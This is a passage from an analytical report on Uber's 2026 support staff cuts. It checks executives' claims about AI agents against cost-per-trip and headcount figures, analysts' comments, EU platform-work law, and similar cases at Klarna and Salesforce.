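| Policy | Engineers have built it into the rules | AI agent looks up the rule on detours | Illustration |
| Decision | Rules grant or refuse the refund | AI agent settles the dispute if it is eligible | Uber's description, with no definition of "eligible" |
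| Escalation | Cases outside the rules go to a person | Ineligible or doubtful cases go to a person | Illustration |

"Eligible" could cover most fare disputes or only a narrow group, such as those over small sums on trips with a clean GPS record. The AI agent may "settle" a dispute without a refund, by telling the rider that the fare was correct. Khosrowshahi gave no figures for either outcome, and he was speaking to investors, who tend to welcome automation. He also did not say when the AI agent started work, so it is unclear whether it was running on 22 July.

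Malkani had already said in February 2025 that AI helped interpret what had happened on a trip when Uber adjusted a fare. In January 2026, Yahoo Finance's *Why Uber Is Letting AI Use “Common Sense” in Customer Service* (2026) reported the chief executive's view that AI guided by context served customers better than a rigid rulebook. The August description is more concrete than either because it names the tools.

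An AI agent for support requests in general seems to have been much further off. On 28 July, six days after the cut, Uber advertised for an engineer to design "an autonomous support agent that resolves customer issues end‑to‑end". In the advertisement, *Staff ML Engineer, Generative AI* (2026), Uber wrote, "We are still at an early stage". The engineer was to design the system's planning, long-term memory and policy controls, and test it on simulated cases. Uber also asked for experience with gradual launches and "kill-switches". Companies don't usually advertise for someone to design a system that already does the job, although a recruiter might call a project "early" to attract ambitious applicants.

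### Whether fragmented processes would defeat an AI agent

Yethadka wrote in the memo that fragmented processes were holding AI back. This is sound as a technical claim, and the disputed fare example, whose details are again invented, illustrates why in three ways.

First, conflicting policies can make an AI agent's decision depend on which text it retrieves. For example, a help article might promise a refund for any detour over 20%, while a saved reply for airport trips tells representatives never to change a fare that the rider accepted in advance. Because the rider was going to the airport, both rules apply. An agent that retrieves the article refunds the $9, and one that retrieves the saved reply refuses. Which text it finds may depend on whether the rider typed "airport". A person who noticed the conflict could ask a colleague which rule was current, and the "tribal" knowledge that Tu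 described would provide the answer.

A trip's price, GPS record and toll charges may also be stored in separate systems. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an account of a 2026 talk by two Uber employees, reports that Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, each with its own interface and way of organising data. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI agents to such services. It makes the connection easier, but it doesn't guarantee that "trip start" means the same thing in two services. If one counts from the driver's acceptance and the other from the pickup, the AI agent may mistake the drive to the pickup for a detour with the rider on board.

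Uber's gateway for language models had a related problem. To protect privacy, the gateway replaced names with numbered placeholders before sending text to outside suppliers. The same person could become number 0 in one text and number 1 in another, and Uber acknowledged that this could lead the software to retrieve the wrong document.

Unclear escalation is the most dangerous of the three. If the rider adds that the driver refused to stop when asked, the complaint is about safety as well as money. If no team is clearly responsible for mixed complaints, the AI agent may refund the $9 and close the case without alerting anyone to the safety issue. Uber would then count the case as a successful automated resolution.

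The trade press lists much the same conditions. CX Today warned against cutting staff before the knowledge, data, processes and routes to a human are ready, and Cole named similar conditions. Neither had evidence from inside Uber, so they show that other professionals agree with Yethadka's claim but don't prove it. An undated Uber job advertisement comes closer to proof, since it describes replacing "fragmented, manual support" with AI-driven automation as a core problem for its engineers.

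The fare dispute AI agent is also the best reason not to read too much into the memo. Uber had it working by 5 August, two weeks after announcing the reorganisation on 22 July, so the reorganisation could hardly have tidied up anything by then. A company can clean up the rules for one kind of complaint in one language and automate that. Yethadka is probably right that scaling AI is difficult, because each further type of request and each further language brings its own exceptions. But Uber could have kept automating support one process at a time without first cutting a tenth of the division.

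### Requests that still need a person

GPS data can show where a car went but not what happened inside it. When a passenger reports an assault, or a driver reports a threat, someone has to listen to both sides, judge whether anyone is in immediate danger and perhaps deal with the police. An error here is far more serious than a $9 mistake. Software can recognise and prioritise such reports, and a model can summarise them, but there is a strong case for leaving the decisions to trained people. Uber's technical accounts don't list the kinds of request the company keeps away from AI agents.

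The law also limits what Uber can automate when dealing with drivers and couriers. A driver can lose their account, and the income from it, after a serious complaint from a rider. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of anyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed. Platforms must also give the staff who oversee automated systems the training and authority to override those systems, and may not dismiss or punish staff for doing so.

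The directive gives people who work through platforms a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system has made or supported. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment for work, it must supply written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The driver can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. (The review procedure excludes people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which may matter for some self-employed drivers.)

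Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until they do, so drivers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for its protections. Drivers already have some protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber's deactivation of several drivers and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A company whose employees simply approve whatever the software recommends therefore risks failing to comply.

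Under these rules, an EU driver could plausibly demand an explanation if an AI agent refunds the disputed $9 and Uber takes the money out of the driver's pay. The rules don't protect the rider, who is a customer. Such a case would most likely come up in Ireland, if Uber counts it among the English-speaking markets where the AI agent works. Uber has not said who bears the cost of these refunds.

The directive protects few customer support jobs. It requires a human decision only in a small class of serious cases, and AI can still gather the evidence and prepare the file. The human can work for Uber or for a contractor.

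### The missing results

Uber has not published an automated resolution rate, error rate or satisfaction score for its AI agents. Its published figures are for tools that help people, and the only figures from randomised tests date from 2018.

Uber almost certainly has data on how well its AI support tools work. Malkani told OpenAI that the company tracks automation rates, resolution speed and customer experience scores, and runs controlled experiments to compare AI-assisted work with the older process. OpenAI's article includes none of the results. OpenAI sells Uber some of the models behind its support platform and, like Writer, published its interview to win more customers. The two interviews are useful for learning which tools Uber bought and what its staff found difficult, but they are poor evidence that the tools work. Ferguson also told Writer that her team was still putting the software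 in place at the time.

The Agentic AI Foundation's account gives a rough idea of the scale, with a count of 60,000 AI agent tasks a week across all of Uber. If every task had closed a support request, together they would have accounted for 1.6% of the 3.75 million weekly contacts in the chat team's plans. Many of the tasks must have been engineering work, which would make the true share lower. But the count may leave out AI agents that deal directly with customers, and it certainly leaves out fixed workflows like the one for cancellation fees. It also predates the announcement of the fare dispute AI agent, which may have added many cases or very few.

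## What Uber's accounts show about headcount, support costs and AI spending

Uber does not publish its automation rates, but it has to publish its costs, which allow a partial check on its executives' explanations. If software had been replacing support staff on a large scale before July 2026, support costs per trip should have been falling quickly. The nearest public measure fell by about 13% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but by only about 2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, just before the July cut.

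### Headcount rose until the summer

Uber's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists about 34,000 employees on 31 December. By 30 June 2026, Uber had about 36,600, an increase of about 2,600, or nearly 8%, during the six months when its executives told investors that AI would slow hiring.

These facts are compatible. In August, Uber said it was hiring less than it had planned for the year, but it has never published the plan. If a company planned to add 4,000 people and added 2,600, its headcount would still rise, and the totals alone wouldn't show that it had slowed its hiring.

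Uber has not explained the increase. Acquisitions may account for part of it. Uber told investors on 5 August that it had "recently closed" its purchase of Getir's Turkish food delivery business, but it did not give the closing date or the number of staff. If the deal closed after June, it added nobody to the June total. Delivery Hero, by far the largest acquisition, can't have contributed, because Uber doesn't expect to complete that deal until the second half of 2027. Uber also set up a new team during the year, AV Labs, which runs hundreds of sensor-equipped cars to collect data for its robotaxi partners.

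The June total also came too early to show the effect of the first two cuts. The July cut was still three weeks away, and at least a few of the people dismissed in June were probably still Uber employees, because some of the California layoff notices filed that month didn't take effect until August.

The 3,300 jobs in the September cut are 9.0% of 36,600 and 9.7% of 34,000, so Uber's "about 10%" is slightly high if it is based on the June total. An exact 10% would imply a workforce of 33,000, meaning that 3,600 people had left over the summer. That seems too many for the June and July cuts to explain, so Uber more likely rounded up or excluded some recently acquired businesses.

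The September cut would leave Uber with about 33,300 employees, more than reversing the growth of the first half of the year. This estimate ignores the July cut, resignations, new hires and acquisitions. Google's company profile still showed 36,600 employees in October or later, almost certainly because it was repeating the June figure. The next annual report should give the actual headcount at the end of December.

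None of these totals includes outsourced support. Apart from employees, the annual report mentions "contractors and consultants" who support Uber's operations, but it does not give their number.

### The operations and support expense

Uber doesn't publish a separate figure for customer support. It includes support representatives' pay and other customer support costs in an expense line called "operations and support". That line also covers the pay of staff who run Uber's business in individual cities, from general managers to the people who deal with drivers, as well as background checks on drivers and a share of corporate overheads.

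The line is still more useful than headcount, because it should include what Uber pays its contractors. If AI agents took over outsourced work, this expense would fall, or at least grow more slowly than the business, even if headcount stayed the same. The best way to adjust for that growth is to divide the expense by the number of trips, which Uber counts as rides and delivery orders combined.

Revenue would be a worse basis for comparison in 2026 because Uber changed its business model in parts of the United Kingdom and now subtracts payments to drivers there from revenue instead of counting them as a cost. The change reduced second-quarter revenue by about $1.1 billion without reducing the number of rides. Operations and support spending appears to have risen as a share of revenue since the third quarter of 2025, but the increase disappears when the $1.1 billion is added back.

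Uber's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports operations and support expense of $735 million and 3,512 million trips for the third quarter of 2025, or 20.9 cents per trip. A year earlier, the expense was $687 million over 2,868 million trips, or 24.0 cents per trip.

The second quarter of 2026 takes more work. Thrift (2026), in *Uber Q2 2026 Earnings*, a blog post on the results, gives 3,867 million trips and says that operations and support rose 16%, but doesn't give the amount in dollars. It can be estimated from the other figures in the post:

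- Revenue of $14,191 million less operating income of $1,890 million leaves total costs of $12,301 million.
- Subtracting the cost of revenue ($7,815 million), research and development ($1,043 million), and marketing and administration ($2,450 million) leaves $993 million for operations and support together with depreciation and amortisation.
- Depreciation and amortisation came to $188 million in the third quarter of 2025. If it was similar in this quarter, operations and support cost about $805 million.

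A second method gives nearly the same answer. Uber spent $1,364 million on operations and support in the first half of 2025, an average of $682 million a quarter. Adding 16% makes $791 million. The true figure is probably close to $800 million.

| Quarter | Operations and support | Trips | Cost per trip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | $687 million | 2,868 million | 24.0 cents |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $735 million | 3,512 million | 20.9 cents |
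| Second quarter of 2026 | About $800 million (estimate) | 3,867 million | About 20.7 cents |
| Third quarter of 2026 | No figure in the published summary | About 4,100 million | Unknown |

secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of Uber's 4 November filing, gives the number of trips for the latest quarter but not this expense. If Uber spent less than about $850 million, the cost per trip would have fallen from 20.9 cents a year earlier.

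In the year to the second quarter of 2026, trips rose 18.3% and the expense rose 16%, so the expense per trip fell by about 2%. That calculation doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, trips had risen 22% and the expense only 7%.

Uber's largest recent gain came well before any of the year's three cuts, when the company mostly described its customer support AI as tools that helped representatives. That timing fits poorly with the view that AI had replaced a growing share of support staff by July 2026. Some of the gain may have come from those tools and from the move to live chat. Much of it could also be economies of scale, since a city doesn't need a second general manager when its trips double.

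Several of Uber's other costs grew faster than operations and support in the second quarter of 2026. Research and development rose 24%, sales and marketing 25%, and general and administrative expense 40%. Cost growth alone would therefore not have made customer support the first place to look for cuts.

### What distorts the cost per trip

City operations staff are probably the biggest obstacle to seeing changes in customer service costs in Uber's accounts. Uber launched in more than 100 new cities around the second quarter of 2026, and each needs people to recruit drivers and deal with local officials. Their pay could offset a fall in the cost of answering customers.

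Acquisitions add staff and orders, but seldom in the same proportion as the existing business. Uber's freight business, which grew by about a quarter in that period, adds costs but not trips, because shipments don't count as trips. The mix of trips also matters, because a delivery can probably go wrong in more ways than a short ride. Growth in cheap motorbike rides slowed in Brazil while delivery growth sped up.

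Exchange rates also affected the comparison. They added about two percentage points to the growth of gross bookings (the total that customers pay) in the second quarter of 2026, but had no noticeable effect in the third quarter of 2025. They probably also raised the dollar cost of wages paid abroad. Without that effect, the cost per trip might have fallen by closer to 4% than 2%, which is still much less than 13%.

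Uber has not said which expense line includes the fees for the AI models used in customer support. If the fees are in operations and support, that line shows the wage savings minus those fees. If they are recorded elsewhere, the operations and support line overstates the savings from automation.

### How visible the July cut could be

Even without these distortions, the July cut may be too small to see in Uber's accounts. The table below uses the same three illustrative sizes for community operations as the earlier calculation of what 10% might mean. It assumes each lost job had cost Uber $100,000 a year, which is a guess.

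| Jobs lost | Saving per quarter | Share of an $800 million expense | Saving per trip |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | $7.5 million | 0.9% | 0.2 cents |
| 800 | $20 million | 2.5% | 0.5 cents |
| 1,500 | $37.5 million | 4.7% | 0.9 cents |

The cost per trip had fallen by three cents in one year without these cuts, so a further fall of half a cent could have many causes.

Uber's accounts will probably never show what the July cut saved unless the company publishes a figure for community operations alone. The San Francisco dismissals took effect on 21 September, so Uber could save those salaries for only ten days of the third quarter. It may also have had to record severance pay for both the July and September cuts in that quarter, so the layoffs could raise third-quarter expenses. The fourth quarter is the first that could reflect a full quarter of savings from July, but by then they will be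 mixed with savings from a much larger cut.

### Profits and restructuring charges

Uber was not short of money when it made the cuts. Second-quarter revenue was $14.2 billion, up 12%, and operating income rose 30%. Net income rose 77% to $2.4 billion, but this overstates how well the business did because it includes a $1.6 billion gain on Uber's shares in other companies. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, was $10.1 billion over twelve months.

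Krishnamurthy, the finance chief, called the savings from the earlier cuts modest, which is plausible next to sums this large. Even in the largest case in the table, Uber would save $150 million a year, about 2% of operating income at the second-quarter rate.

Uber's third-quarter revenue rose 10% to $14.8 billion, according to a summary on secwatch.observer. Operating income was $1.4 billion, up 30% from a year earlier but nearly half a billion dollars lower than in the previous quarter. The summary doesn't mention a restructuring charge, the usual name for severance and other reorganisation costs.

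Uber also publishes an adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain costs. In the third quarter it was $2.3 billion, about $0.9 billion above the official figure, compared with a gap of about $0.2 billion in the second quarter. Severance for the September cut may well be part of the third-quarter gap, because Uber's 2025 earnings release lists restructuring costs among the items that separate its adjusted forecasts from official profit.

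Severance is unlikely to account for the whole gap. If each of the 3,300 people received $100,000, a generous amount, the total would be $330 million. The gap was also about $0.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when there was no cut on this scale and Uber's administrative expense had nearly doubled from the year before. The same release also lists legal settlements and changes in tax reserves, which can easily exceed severance costs, as items of this kind.

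No one on the November earnings call mentioned support costs, headcount, job cuts or severance, according to the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The analysts' questions focused on robotaxis, groceries and a shortage of drivers. The one question about AI agents was about agents that customers might use to book rides and order meals, both in Uber's own app and through outside assistants. Krishnamurthy said that in a week with about 320 million trips, AI agents had produced about 500 delivery orders and four rides.

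### Whether the cuts paid for AI

Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months. It also set a monthly allowance of $1,500 per employee for AI tools. If all 36,600 employees used the full allowance, it would cost about $659 million a year. The actual cost must be lower, because few employees outside engineering are likely to use that much.

The September cut could have covered about three-quarters of a bill of that size. At an assumed cost of $150,000 per job, cutting 3,300 jobs would save $495 million a year, and the savings from each job would cover the full allowances of about eight remaining employees. The July cut would have saved far less, between $30 million and $150 million a year on the assumptions in the table above.

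The dates fit less well with the idea that the cuts were meant to cover AI overspending, because Uber made the largest cut after it had brought its AI bill under control. The overrun came in the spring, and Uber responded then by slowing hiring. By 5 August, four weeks before the September cut, Uber was describing its AI spending as "broadly stable". It had moved some tasks to cheaper models, changed the default settings, and let employees see what they were spending. The price it paid per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers charge, had fallen over several months while use kept growing.

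Uber could also have paid the bill without cutting any jobs. The full allowance for every employee would have cost about $165 million in the second quarter. In the same quarter, Uber spent $510 million on share buybacks and about $4 billion on building its stake in Delivery Hero.

None of this rules out a link between AI spending and the job cuts. Large companies set budgets for each department, and a finance chief can make managers choose between software and staff even when the company has billions to spare. Krishnamurthy said in May that he was making that trade, though he was talking about hiring. The accounts show that Uber could afford both AI and its staff, but not how its managers chose between them. Testing this would require the AI spending and the staff budget of community operations for the same months, and Uber has published neither.

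Osmonbekov (2026), in *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*, reported for Fortune that Khosrowshahi planned to reinvest the savings from the September cut in growth. The article's headline linked the cut to robotaxis. Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving vehicles over the coming years, about fifteen times the annual cost of the full AI allowance. If the job cuts helped to pay for any kind of AI, it is more likely to be self-driving cars than coding tools or customer service software.

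## How analysts, investors, workers and customers reacted

Two industry analysts gave the most detailed outside comments on the July cut, and both doubted that AI had already replaced the people Uber dismissed. Uber's share price hardly moved. The coverage includes no reaction from dismissed employees, unions or politicians, and very little from drivers.

### Kathy Ross on preparing for AI

Kathy Ross, a vice president and analyst at the technology research and advisory firm Gartner, wrote in an email to CX Dive that job cuts are often reported as driven by AI "when the story is more nuanced". She wanted to "decouple" Uber's cut from any present success with AI, and thought the company was restructuring to prepare for success later.

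Ross was commenting on Yethadka's memo, so her agreement adds an expert's judgement but no new facts about Uber. Other evidence supports her. Six days after the cut, Uber was still advertising for an engineer to design a general AI agent for support, and its operations and support expense per trip had fallen by only about 2% in a year.

The fare dispute AI agent is the main evidence against Ross's view. She wrote in July, before Uber told investors about the agent, and CX Dive reprinted her comment without an update in its article on the August earnings call. One working AI agent doesn't refute her, but "decouple" may be too strong a word. Seeing software settle fare disputes gives a manager more reason to reorganise everything else, so a small success with AI could be part of the motive for the preparation.

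Her reading also leaves the same gap as Yethadka's memo, because it doesn't explain why preparing for AI should take fewer people.

### Kate Leggett on AI as an excuse

Kate Leggett, a vice president and principal analyst at the research firm Forrester, was more suspicious. According to CX Dive's summary, she thinks companies use AI as an excuse for large layoffs, though her quoted words are a little milder. She wrote that companies are using AI to reduce headcount, and "perhaps they overhired during the pandemic", or perhaps they need to move money from staff to infrastructure. CX Dive noted that she did not know the particulars of Uber's customer service, so her explanations are about companies in general.

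Pandemic overhiring is a weak explanation for Uber's cuts, because the company shed nearly a quarter of its staff in May 2020. It could have overhired later. In his September memo, Khosrowshahi blamed years of fast growth for too much coordination, which is close to admitting overhiring, and total headcount rose by about 2,600 in the first half of 2026. But Uber has never published the size of community operations for any year, so outsiders can't check whether that division grew too large.

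The idea that Uber was moving money from staff to technology has more support. Krishnamurthy told investors in May that Uber was trading off AI spending against hiring, but by August he was calling AI spending stable and the savings from job cuts modest. He also said on Uber's earnings call that savings would allow the company to reinvest in "driving our marketplace", for the benefit of customers, drivers and couriers. He did not mention spending them on AI. The word "infrastructure" probably fits Oracle, which was on CX Dive's list of companies making similar cuts, better than it fits Uber. Oracle builds data centres, while Uber buys much of its AI from suppliers.

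"Excuse" is also an odd word for what Uber did. If the company had wanted to blame AI for its layoffs, it would presumably have done so more consistently. Instead, it denied any link to AI in June, put AI last of three aims in July and left it out of the chief executive's memo in September.

Leggett agreed with Yethadka about the technology, saying that every AI project she could see into began with a clean-up of old systems, knowledge, data and processes. This is consistent with her suspicion, since a company can need that clean-up and still use AI to make an ordinary saving sound better. She expected many companies to fail at the clean-up, and some to rehire the support representatives they had laid off, as she said Klarna had. If Uber rehired through its contractors, its own headcount would not show it.

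### Uber's case

Uber did not reply to CX Dive before publication. But it never claimed in its published July statements that software had taken over the dismissed employees' work, so Ross's interpretation conflicts more with some of the headlines than with Uber's statements.

In written remarks to investors on 5 August, Uber said that its AI agent for fare disputes improved the "speed and quality of customer support". The claim about speed is easy to believe, because software can fetch a GPS record and compare routes while a customer would still be waiting in a queue. The claim about quality is harder to judge, because Uber gave no figures for errors or repeat complaints.

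If Yethadka's account is accurate, Uber was simplifying an organisation that needed it and expected AI to work better afterwards. Neither analyst offered evidence against this, but their comments raise the question of how much of the 10% Uber would have cut anyway. The company has not answered it.

### How the press split

Articles for human resources managers and customer service professionals disagreed over whether AI had replaced staff or Uber had reorganised to use AI. Renascence, a customer experience consultancy, reported that Uber had attributed the cut to wider automation of rider and driver queries, but that explanation does not appear in the published statements. Cole, writing for CX Today, argued that the cuts were not simply a matter of AI replacing support representatives, and considered Yethadka's line about fragmented processes the most important one for the trade.

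Some outlets expressed both views. The Next Web wrote in its headline that Uber "blames AI", but ended its article with the more careful judgement that Uber wanted a leaner team "it can wire AI into". It also warned that "AI efficiency" could be a "tidy label" for ordinary cost-cutting. HRD, which called AI the primary driver before qualifying the claim, also used the phrase "tidy label" in its warning. It may well have taken the phrase from The Next Web, which it cited for other facts.

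Two reports had more serious problems:

- Mullick (2026), in *Uber to cut 10% of customer service roles citing AI*, relied on a post by LayoffAI, an account on X that tracks layoffs. The article said that Uber had not publicly confirmed the cuts, although a spokesperson had confirmed them to Bloomberg the day before. It also called the June cut in human resources "AI-linked", which Uber had denied. To Mullick's credit, the article did point out that nobody knew how much work would pass to AI.
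- HR Katha's *Uber cuts its customer service headcount by 10%, bets big on AI* (2026) explained the July cut with a memo by Jill Hazelbaker about fragmented teams and overlapping responsibilities. This appears to be her June memo to the People division. The article added that Uber had "clarified" that AI was enabling the shift while the layoffs were about efficiency. That would be an important statement if Uber made it, but the article gives no source for it and had already mixed up two rounds of cuts.

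Nearly all the outlets relied on Bloomberg's report of one memo and one emailed statement, and Cole took the comments by Ross and Leggett from CX Dive. A majority of outlets on one side is therefore weak evidence that that side is right.

### Investors

Uber's shares were "largely unchanged" in after-hours trading on 22 July, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star. This is weak evidence about AI, because a cut of this size should hardly move the price even if investors liked it.

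*Uber Slashes Customer Service Jobs to Streamline Global Operational Structure* (Raghunath, 2026), a post on an investment research site, gives a share price of $70 that day. It puts Uber's $13.7 billion purchase of Delivery Hero at about 9% of Uber's market value, which implies a value of roughly $152 billion. The post wrongly says that the purchase had closed, but this doesn't affect the calculation. The illustrative savings from the July cut were between $30 million and $150 million a year. The results below assume that investors would value a lasting saving at 20 times its annual amount.

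| What investors might have concluded | Annual saving | Added value | Change in a $70 share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small cut, no wider lesson | $30 million | $0.6 billion | $0.28 (0.4%) |
| Large cut, no wider lesson | $150 million | $3 billion | $1.38 (2%) |
| AI will soon remove a quarter of the operations and support expense | $800 million | $16 billion | $7.37 (10.5%) |

Normal daily price movements would hide the first change and might hide the second. The third would have been obvious, so investors do not seem to have taken the announcement as news that AI was about to transform Uber's support costs. They may have dismissed the idea, or they may have expected it since May and already priced it in.

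Later share prices do not show how investors reacted to the job cuts. The shares fell 5.3% on 5 August after Uber missed revenue expectations by about $50 million and gave weak guidance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber shares slide on mixed second quarter results, weak guidance* (2026). The brokers' opinions Raghunath collected were about Delivery Hero, self-driving vehicles and growth in bookings, not the layoffs.

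Eight analysts asked questions on the August call. Only Colantuoni asked about headcount, and he wanted to know whether Uber would reinvest the savings or let them increase profit. None asked whether customer support had become better or worse.

### Employees, unions and politicians

No union or named dismissed employee appears to have commented publicly. The San Francisco dismissals took effect two months after the announcement, and employees who are still on the payroll or waiting for severance pay have good reason not to criticise the company in the press, so their silence doesn't show that they accepted the cut.

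Samfiru Tumarkin LLP, the Canadian law firm, came closest to advising the workers when it urged people to have a severance offer reviewed before signing it. The firm sells such reviews, and it did not report any complaints from Uber employees.

Outsourced support representatives are even less visible. Those who lose work on the Uber account may never find out whether the reason was software, a reorganisation or a cheaper contractor.

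The reports on the cut quote no politician or regulator either. Uber filed layoff notices in California because the law required it, so the notices are not a sign that the state objected.

### Drivers

The Rideshare Guy, a news site for drivers, predicted in its weekly roundup, *Uber Cuts 10% of Customer Service Jobs and Blames AI*, that drivers with account or pay problems would find fewer people to help them. That prediction follows only if Uber dismissed support representatives or bought less outsourced support. Even on the most generous of the earlier assumptions, the July cut removed less than 4% of the people who answer requests. But the effect on drivers also depends on which jobs were cut, because losing a few specialists who review suspended accounts could hurt drivers more than losing several hundred people who handle complaints about cold meals.

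Driver groups had a more urgent dispute that week, over a New York City law that would have required Uber and Lyft to give most drivers 14 days' notice before deactivating them (shutting them out of the app). The same roundup reported that a federal judge, Gregory Woods, had blocked the law just before it was due to take effect on 28 July. Drivers had rallied over the issue the week before.

Well before July, drivers were complaining about automated decisions and the lack of a person to appeal to. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in San Francisco on 20 April, alleging that the company ignores a California requirement to let deactivated drivers appeal (Wallace, 2026, *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). In Australia, drivers claimed that Uber was deactivating them unfairly "in droves", and experts warned that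 it relied too heavily on automated systems, Ittimani (2026) reported in The Guardian. Uber had only a few hundred staff in the country for tens of thousands of drivers.

*Driven Out By AI*, a report by the advocacy group Action Center on Race and the Economy, surveyed 727 American drivers whom ride-hailing companies had deactivated in the previous five years, and described a broken appeals process. Because the survey covers deactivated drivers, it can document what went wrong for them but not how common the problem is among drivers in general. It also includes other companies besides Uber.

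*New App "Upgrade" Denies Phone Support and Endangers Drivers and Public*, an anonymous post on a drivers' forum from April 2025 or earlier, complains that Uber had replaced phone support with an AI chatbot, and that this pushed drivers who needed help to type while driving. One angry post is poor evidence of what Uber did across its business. But typing while driving is dangerous, and a company that counts only how many chats its software closes would miss that danger.

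### Customers and the missing measure of quality

CX Dive noted in its report on the cut that customers frequently complain about Uber's support on Trustpilot, a review site. Those complaints predate the cut and don't seem to have hurt the business much, since Uber told investors in August that retention of its delivery customers had reached a multi-year high.

New reviews would not reveal the effect of the cut either. People write reviews when they are angry or delighted, and they usually can't tell whether an Uber employee, a contractor's employee or software dealt with them. Suppose that one in ten of Uber's 3.75 million weekly support contacts goes badly, and that one in a thousand of those customers writes a review. That makes 375 bad reviews a week. If the failure rate rose to 11%, an extra 37,500 customers a week would have a bad experience, but only about 37 more bad reviews would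 appear. News coverage of the layoffs could easily prompt that many by itself. (Apart from the number of contacts, which comes from Uber's planning figures, these numbers are invented.)

A proper test of how the July cut affected customer service would compare the same kinds of request before and after it, recording how long each took, whether the answer was right and whether the customer had to write again. No such comparison appears to be public. Uber could make one from its own records, but it would have little time to study the July cut separately because it announced the much larger September cut six weeks later.

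## What followed when other companies cut support staff and cited AI

Klarna, Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut customer support staff, or tried to, before Uber did, and all three claimed that AI was already doing part of the work. Klarna later resumed hiring people but kept its AI assistant. Salesforce said it had about 4,000 fewer support staff and had moved hundreds of people to other jobs. Commonwealth Bank admitted within weeks that it still needed the 45 employees it had planned to dismiss.

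### Klarna's 700 full-time equivalents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced that its new chatbot was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, published the results of the first month. The chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers resolved their issues in less than two minutes, down from 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customer satisfaction matched that of human support. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

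The 700 figure measures work, not people, and it is hard to reconcile with the number of conversations. If 700 people each worked 160 hours a month, they would have less than three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna may have assumed that a support representative handles several chats at once, or many of the conversations may have achieved little. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tried the assistant and found that it "recites exact docs and passes me on to human support fast", according to IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago*. He was only one customer, and he tried it in its first days, but an assistant that works as he described could hold millions of conversations and resolve few of them without a human.

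It is also unclear how many people lost their jobs. CX Dive reports that Klarna laid off support representatives, while Computer Weekly describes the whole company shrinking more gradually, from about 5,500 people to fewer than 3,000, as staff left and AI took on their work. The 700 layoffs in the IBTimes headline took place in 2022, before Klarna adopted ChatGPT's business version in 2023, so the assistant can't have replaced those workers. The 700 figure also doesn't distinguish between Klarna's own employees and outsourced support.

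In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that customers should always be able to speak to a human, and described the new workforce as an "Uber type". *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, investor research by Sacra, explains that Klarna was recruiting from among its customers, who could log in when there was work.

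Kate Leggett, the Forrester analyst who also commented on Uber, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment". She said customers complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost experienced staff who could handle harder questions. She also wondered whether Klarna had its September 2025 stock market listing in mind when it presented its savings.

Klarna has never conceded that the assistant failed. In May 2025 a spokesperson said that it handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. The 82% matches the first month's fall from 11 minutes to two, and the other two figures are also the same as in that month. Unless the assistant's performance had hardly changed in more than a year, Klarna was repeating its launch results, which can't show how good the service was by the time the company began hiring again.

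In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose to $50 million for the quarter, from $42 million a year earlier, but its active users grew faster, by 32% to 114 million. The cost per active user therefore fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents, or roughly 10%. Economies of scale may explain some of that drop, as at Uber, but it is consistent with a real saving from AI.

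The rise from 700 to 853 is 22%, less than the growth in users, so the assistant was probably not taking over a growing share of the work. However, Klarna may have changed how it converts the assistant's work into an equivalent number of agents.

Little new information on staffing is available for 2026. Sacra gives "more than 850" for the start of the year, repeating the November figure. On 17 November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage, as announced in its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). The assistant helps shoppers with returns and bookings, and only a small group had access at first, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026). Klarna clearly still trusts AI to deal with its customers. It resumed hiring but kept the automation, so the popular story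 that it replaced people with a chatbot and then changed its mind is only half right.

### Salesforce's 4,000 fewer support staff

Salesforce sells customer management software, including AI agents called Agentforce. In July 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, argued that AI made people much more productive but was not reliable enough to automate whole jobs, as Kahn reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment* (2025).

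By early September Benioff was describing a much larger effect, saying on a podcast that Salesforce had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and people about as many. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* quotes him giving the same even split as a percentage.

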